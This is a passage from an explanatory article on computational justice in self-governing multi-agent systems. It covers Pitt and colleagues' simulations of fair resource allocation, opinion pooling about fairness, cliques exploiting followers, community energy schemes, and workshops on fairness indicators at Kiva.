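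Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer. But their harvests were less equal than those of groups with a fixed leader that had a "prosocial" personality, meaning it valued the group's reward as well as its own. Among eight GPT-4o agents with honest prompts, the equality score, on which 1 means equal harvests, was 0.79 under elected leaders and 0.97 under a fixed prosocial leader. The prosocial leader's groups also harvested more (221 units against 179) and lasted longer (5.8 cycles against 4.5). Groups with a fixed competitive leader exhausted the stock in about one cycle, and elections reduced the risk of keeping such a leader.

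Faulkner and colleagues did not test Rescher's claims. Nobody in their groups allocated resources. Each agent heard the winning policy and then decided privately how much to take. The simulations also ran for only six cycles, which left little time for unequal rounds to balance out. However, their elections cast doubt on Pitt's assumption that agents vote for whatever favours them. The language-model voters mostly chose altruistic or prosocial candidates, and competitive candidates often received no votes, although Gemini's voters sometimes favoured a candidate who put its own gain first. If such agents voted on the canons, some might support a canon that moved them down the queue, for the sake of the pool. The vote would then be closer to Rescher's own test, which is the benefit to the group.

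## Interactional justice: whether members feel fairly treated

Pitt and his co-authors measured fairness from the head's records of what each member asked for and received, but the members may judge it differently. A household that has gone without power on three evenings may not know that its neighbours went without the month before. If it concludes that it is being treated unfairly, it may leave or start to cheat, even if the shares would have evened out by the end of the year.

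The satisfaction score in LPG' was a first attempt to represent whether members feel fairly treated, and Pitt and colleagues called it "rudimentary". The score falls by the same amount whether an agent went without because others had stronger claims or because the head passed it over to serve a friend.

### Five kinds of justice

Pitt, Busquets and Riveret placed the problem within a wider programme called computational justice, which brings ideas of justice from the social sciences into software and takes the results back to social settings. They distinguish five kinds:

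- Natural justice is the right of members to take part in decisions that affect them and to see the relevant information.
- Distributive justice concerns who gets what.
- Retributive justice concerns the treatment of those who break the rules, including proportionate penalties and a chance to appeal.
- Procedural justice concerns whether the procedures are fair, transparent and worth what they cost.
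- Interactional justice concerns how well those in charge treat the members and explain their decisions to them.

The sanctions experiment, in which monitoring could use up the whole pool, shows how these kinds depend on each other. An agent in that game notices a theft only when it cannot collect its full allocation. In an example from Pitt and colleagues, the head allocates 0.404 to agent p, which takes 0.535. Agent g is allocated 0.409 but finds only 0.278 left, so it is short by the 0.131 that p took beyond its allocation. Agent g's report gives the head the power to check more often, and a check on p gives the head the power to punish p.

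A system of penalties can be sound as retributive justice and still fail as procedural justice if its checks use more resources than the cheating they prevent would have taken. That leaves less to share, which is a problem for distributive justice. Harsher penalties did not necessarily help when most agents were honest. Since the best settings depended on who was in the group, Pitt and colleagues concluded that the members should choose them, which is a matter of natural justice. To choose well, the members need a way to judge how the whole arrangement is treating them, a task Pitt and colleagues give to procedural and interactional justice.

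### From workplaces to software

The idea of interactional justice comes from research on organisations. In 1993 the psychologist Jerald Greenberg divided it into interpersonal justice, which is how well decision makers treat the people under them, and informational justice, which is how well they explain their procedures and decisions. For example, an employee may accept missing a promotion if her manager tells her politely and gives reasons, but resent the same decision if she reads it on a notice board.

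In *Interactional Justice for Sustainable Management of Common-Pool Resources* (2017), Pitt and Diaconescu kept the interpersonal part but replaced the explanations with communication among the members. Their process has three steps:

1. Each agent judges, by its own standards, how the institution is treating it.
2. The agents share their judgements through a social network and form a collective one.
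3. If the collective judgement is bad, they change the rules.

This suits open systems, because it can work even if the head is dishonest and explains nothing. But members may complain either because the rules are unfair or because nobody has told them why the rules are fair. A good explanation could settle the second complaint with little effort, whereas Pitt and Diaconescu's third step only changes the rules.

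Pitt and Diaconescu based that step on quasi-stability, an idea they took from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby and the philosopher John Rawls. As they describe Ashby's idea, a quasi-stable system goes through disruption and then settles into a new stable configuration. A thermostat, by contrast, brings a room back to its old temperature. Rawls applied the idea to justice, arguing that when changed circumstances make the institutions of a well-ordered society unjust, its members reform them "and justice is restored". Pitt and Diaconescu suggest that a community energy scheme could do the same. For instance, if half the households in a street bought electric cars, the old rules might stop working, and after months of complaints the residents might settle on new ones.

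Ashby's idea implies only that the system will reach some stable state, and rule by a small clique can also be stable. Whether the new arrangement is just depends on how well the members can collectively tell justice from injustice.

### The 2017 simulation

Pitt tested the process in a 2017 conference paper, *Interactional justice and self-governance of open self-organising systems*. He and Mertzani describe what appears to be the same simulation in the 2024 course *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, which includes their lecture on distributive justice.

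Thirty agents share a pool for 100 rounds. They are linked in a random social network, where each has apparently four or five acquaintances on average. The group uses one of six simple allocation methods: smallest demand first, largest demand first, taking turns, equal rationing, agents with official roles first, or random.

The agents use Rescher's claims privately to judge the results of these methods, none of which uses the claims itself. Each agent has its own selection from a list of six, which includes length of membership, average contribution and average allocation. For each claim, it ranks the agents by that claim and calculates the fraction of pairs that the actual allocation put in the same order. If the order under a claim is x, y, z and the actual order was y, x, z, two of the three pairs match and the score is 0.67. Because agents choose and weight the claims differently, two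 of them can disagree about whether the same allocation was fair.

Each agent has three scores: its utility as a fraction of the ideal, its satisfaction, and its fairness score. It exchanges these with its acquaintances and calculates how equal each score is among them, as 1 minus the Gini index. A weighted sum of the three scores and the three equality measures gives the agent's "mindset", which is its initial opinion of how the institution is treating it.

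Half of the terms in this sum reward equality, whether the scores are high or low. Suppose all six weights are equal and two acquaintances each score 0.2 on everything. Both have a mindset of 0.6, because their scores are equal. If one of them rises to 0.8 on everything, its mindset rises to 0.75 and the other's falls to 0.45. The average mindset is still 0.6, although one agent is much better off and the other is no worse off.

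The agents then exchange opinions for 50 rounds. In each round, an agent takes a weighted average of its own and its acquaintances' opinions, then gives more weight in future to those whose opinions are close to its mindset. For example, an agent with a mindset of 0.4 might start by giving equal weight to two acquaintances, one with an opinion of 0.5 and the other with 0.9. After one round, it gives the first about 1.6 times as much weight as the second.

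Pitt and Mertzani report that none of the six methods produced a distribution that the agents individually thought fair. After exchanging opinions, however, the agents collectively found the outcome satisfactory if it was the "same for everyone". This result is much less surprising given the formula for the mindset.

In the abstract of a seminar at the University of Otago (2017), Pitt wrote that the system was quasi-stable when agents pooled their opinions but would collapse if it relied on individual measures alone. He called this work in progress and gave no figures or explanation. Pooling may stabilise the system because an agent having a bad run stays in the group if its acquaintances are content. If the agents are taking turns, it is right to stay, because its turn will come. But an agent that never gets a turn might also stay because its acquaintances are content.

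It is also debatable whether a program's mindset has much to do with feeling, since it is a number that the designer has defined. A group of programs can still use this number to decide when to revise its rules, even if the programs feel nothing. But the number can predict how people will react only if their sense of fairness follows a similar formula.

Some evidence from people points in that direction. *The social construction of fairness*, a study of workers at a telecommunications company, found that employees' views of how fairly the company treated them were associated with a colleague's views. This fits Pitt's assumption that judgements spread through a network, but colleagues may also agree because the same manager treats them the same way. Employees who had relationships with more managers also tended to feel more fairly treated. They may have been right about their own treatment,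 but their opinion would be a poor guide to how everyone else was treated.

### Who shapes the collective judgement

Pitt and Mertzani start from Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that if jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. With 25 jurors who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. But Pitt's agents influence each other before they reach a conclusion, so their judgments aren't independent. If all 25 jurors followed one of them, they would be right only 60% of the time.

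In a second experiment, a corrupt allocator favoured the members of a clique. Pitt and Mertzani found that the agents could not distinguish this from a simple allocation method, and that exchanging opinions still led them towards the view that things were the same for everyone. Agents with more confidence in their own judgement were less likely to adopt this view. A fully connected clique had even more control and could take too much, apparently without consequences, but outsiders who were all connected to each other could resist it. Pitt and Mertzani observe that an oligarchy therefore has an interest in keeping outsiders divided.

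Perret, Powers, Pitt and colleagues followed up this work in *Can justice be fair when it is blind?*. They simulated 500 agents, 25 of which made up the leader and a clique. The leader decided how unequally to divide the resources, on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1. Each agent judged its share against an equal one, then averaged its judgement with those of the agents linked to it. If this average exceeded the agent's tolerance for unfairness, the agent became defiant. When more than a tenth of the population was defiant, the leader and clique lost their positions.

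With the followers' tolerance fixed, the inequality a leader could get away with ranged from 0.35 to 0.71, depending on the network. At 0.35 the leader receives about twice as much as an ordinary follower, and at 0.71 about four times as much. Leaders could get away with more inequality when the clique had many links and the followers had few. The clique members were well treated and spread their good opinion of the leader, while followers had little contact with each other.

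More links among the followers reduced the inequality, but less so when Perret and colleagues let tolerance evolve along with the leader's behaviour. Followers who defied the leader lost out and achieved nothing unless enough others joined in, so followers came to tolerate some inequality even in a random network where the clique had no extra influence. Accurate information is therefore not enough to prevent inequality if members would lose too much by acting on it.

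### Community energy and the smart meter

Pitt and Diaconescu apply interactional justice to a community energy scheme, in which neighbouring houses generate solar or wind power, store some of it and share it. In their design, the households divide the energy by legitimate claims, set the weights of those claims themselves and vote on the rules. Smart meters do the monitoring.

Software can coordinate the neighbourhood's refrigerators without anyone noticing, or find a good time to run a washing machine before a deadline that the household sets. It alerts people only when they need to act, for example to prevent an overload. This is convenient because residents don't have to attend to everything, but they can hardly judge how fairly software treats them in decisions they never see.

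Households also need data about their neighbours, because a household cannot tell from its own readings whether others fared better. In 2017, Pitt and Diaconescu complained that the smart meters being installed across Europe served the electricity companies rather than households. Households could not opt out, did not own the meters and could not add their own software. Pitt and Diaconescu argued that smartphones had spread much more easily partly because people choose and own them and get a service in return for their data.

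Pitt and Diaconescu wanted households to control the meters and link them together. The community would then govern both the energy and the data about it as commons, under the same kind of rules. This would reduce a distant company's power over the household, but neighbours might learn more about each other's habits, since electricity use can reveal when people are at home. Pitt and Diaconescu did not test the design in a real neighbourhood, and they called the process of interactional justice a subject for ongoing research.

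### Athens, the Megabike and the cost of talking

Pitt turned to Josiah Ober, a scholar of classical Athens, for better ways to pool judgements. Ober argues that Athens outperformed rival city-states of similar size and resources because it was good at organising useful knowledge. Its citizens pooled what they knew to make decisions, coordinated their actions, and recorded what worked in laws they could still amend. Sharing knowledge improved a person's reputation, communication was easy, and the Athenians had ways to sift out false or irrelevant information.

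Pitt's 2017 model has little of this sifting. Its agents give more weight to acquaintances who agree with them, whether or not those acquaintances are right. *Knowledge Management for Self-Organised Resource Allocation* (2019) turns three principles drawn from ancient Athens into procedures for sharing a common pool. Burth Kurka, Pitt and Ober report that these gave robust ways to perceive fairness, allocate resources and punish offenders. They wanted a group to be free to change its rules without a faction using that freedom to take control. Athens is an awkward model for this, because its citizens were themselves a minority who excluded women and slaves from their deliberations.

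Deliberation also takes time and energy. In the 2017 simulation, if each agent sends its opinion to four or five acquaintances in each of 50 rounds, the group sends roughly 6,500 messages to reach one collective judgement. For battery-powered sensors, sending that many messages could do more harm than an unfair allocation.

*Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations* (Scott, Mertzani and colleagues, 2024), which Pitt again co-authored, is mainly about this burden. In its game, each group of agents rides a "megabike" in search of boxes of energy while avoiding a threat that can end the ride. The group has to agree on where to go, who leads, who may join, how to catch shirkers, how to respond to a crisis and how to share what it finds. The rules come from several sources, including Rescher's legitimate claims, Ostrom's institutions and manuals of parliamentary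 procedure.

If the agents debated six such matters in each of 100 rounds, and played the game 100 times, they would hold 60,000 debates. Scott and colleagues propose that they instead negotiate a "social contract" at the start of each game, which requires only 100 negotiations. The contract consists of numerical rules that exclude most options. For instance, a box must be within 100 units and yield at least 1.5 times its distance. Ideally, only one option remains, so the agents don't need to debate it.

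Being able to change the rules still mattered. In one experiment with 100 agents, a rule limited how far away a box could be. Agents proposed to relax the limit by 5% when their energy was below half, and to tighten it by 5% otherwise. With 2.5 boxes per agent, they survived for about 80 rounds if they could change the rule and about 40 if they could not. This supports the idea that groups should adapt their institutions to circumstances. However, the agents based their proposals on their energy levels, not on whether they thought the rule was unjust.

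Scott and colleagues concluded that contracts perform better than deliberation, but they left the direct comparison to future work. They plan to measure the agents' happiness by counting how many leave a bike or lose their place on it. This count would miss unhappy agents who stay because they have nowhere better to go.

### What people ask for

In *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2020), Pitt, Dryzek and Ober acknowledged that they still needed a convincing example of a sustainable system of this kind. In *Self-governing systems* (2025), Pitt, Mertzani and Ober returned to systems that combine human and artificial intelligence, and said that people's consent to the rules should be legitimate, informed and revocable. Informed consent brings back the explanations that Pitt and Diaconescu left out of their definition.

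Explanations and respect also matter to people who work with a real allocation system. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) worked with Kiva, a nonprofit through which people lend small sums, usually $25, to borrowers around the world. Kiva's software recommends loans to lenders and so influences which borrowers receive money. The researchers held workshops with nine employees from five departments and asked them how they would recognise fairness.

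Under interactional justice, the employees were most concerned with the dignity of borrowers. A photograph helps a lender see the borrower as a person, but a large picture of a smiling face may draw lenders away from an equally deserving loan. Lenders also need context to understand a borrower's situation, yet many don't read it. Kiva had already reduced its borrower pages to a short summary that lenders can expand. Proposed indicators included the emotion conveyed by photographs and the depth and quality of the information. Pitt's mindset formula has no similar indicators, because it is based on what agents receive and how equal their scores are.

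Some employees worried about "playing God" by deciding for lenders which loans deserve attention. One suggested rotating the loans, as a farmers' market rotates its stalls so that every vendor gets the best place at some point in the year. This is the same idea as taking turns with a common pool.

The employees could agree on some indicators of outcomes, such as how many loans close to their deadline get funded, but found it much harder to say how Kiva could measure whether people feel fairly treated. One employee was unsure whether it was unfair that some lenders had lost money without understanding that this could happen, though the lenders probably thought it was. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues therefore intend the indicators as a basis for discussion among people with different views. Pitt's agents instead reduce such differences to a single number and average it. The workshops included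 only Kiva's employees, so borrowers couldn't say there whether they felt fairly treated.
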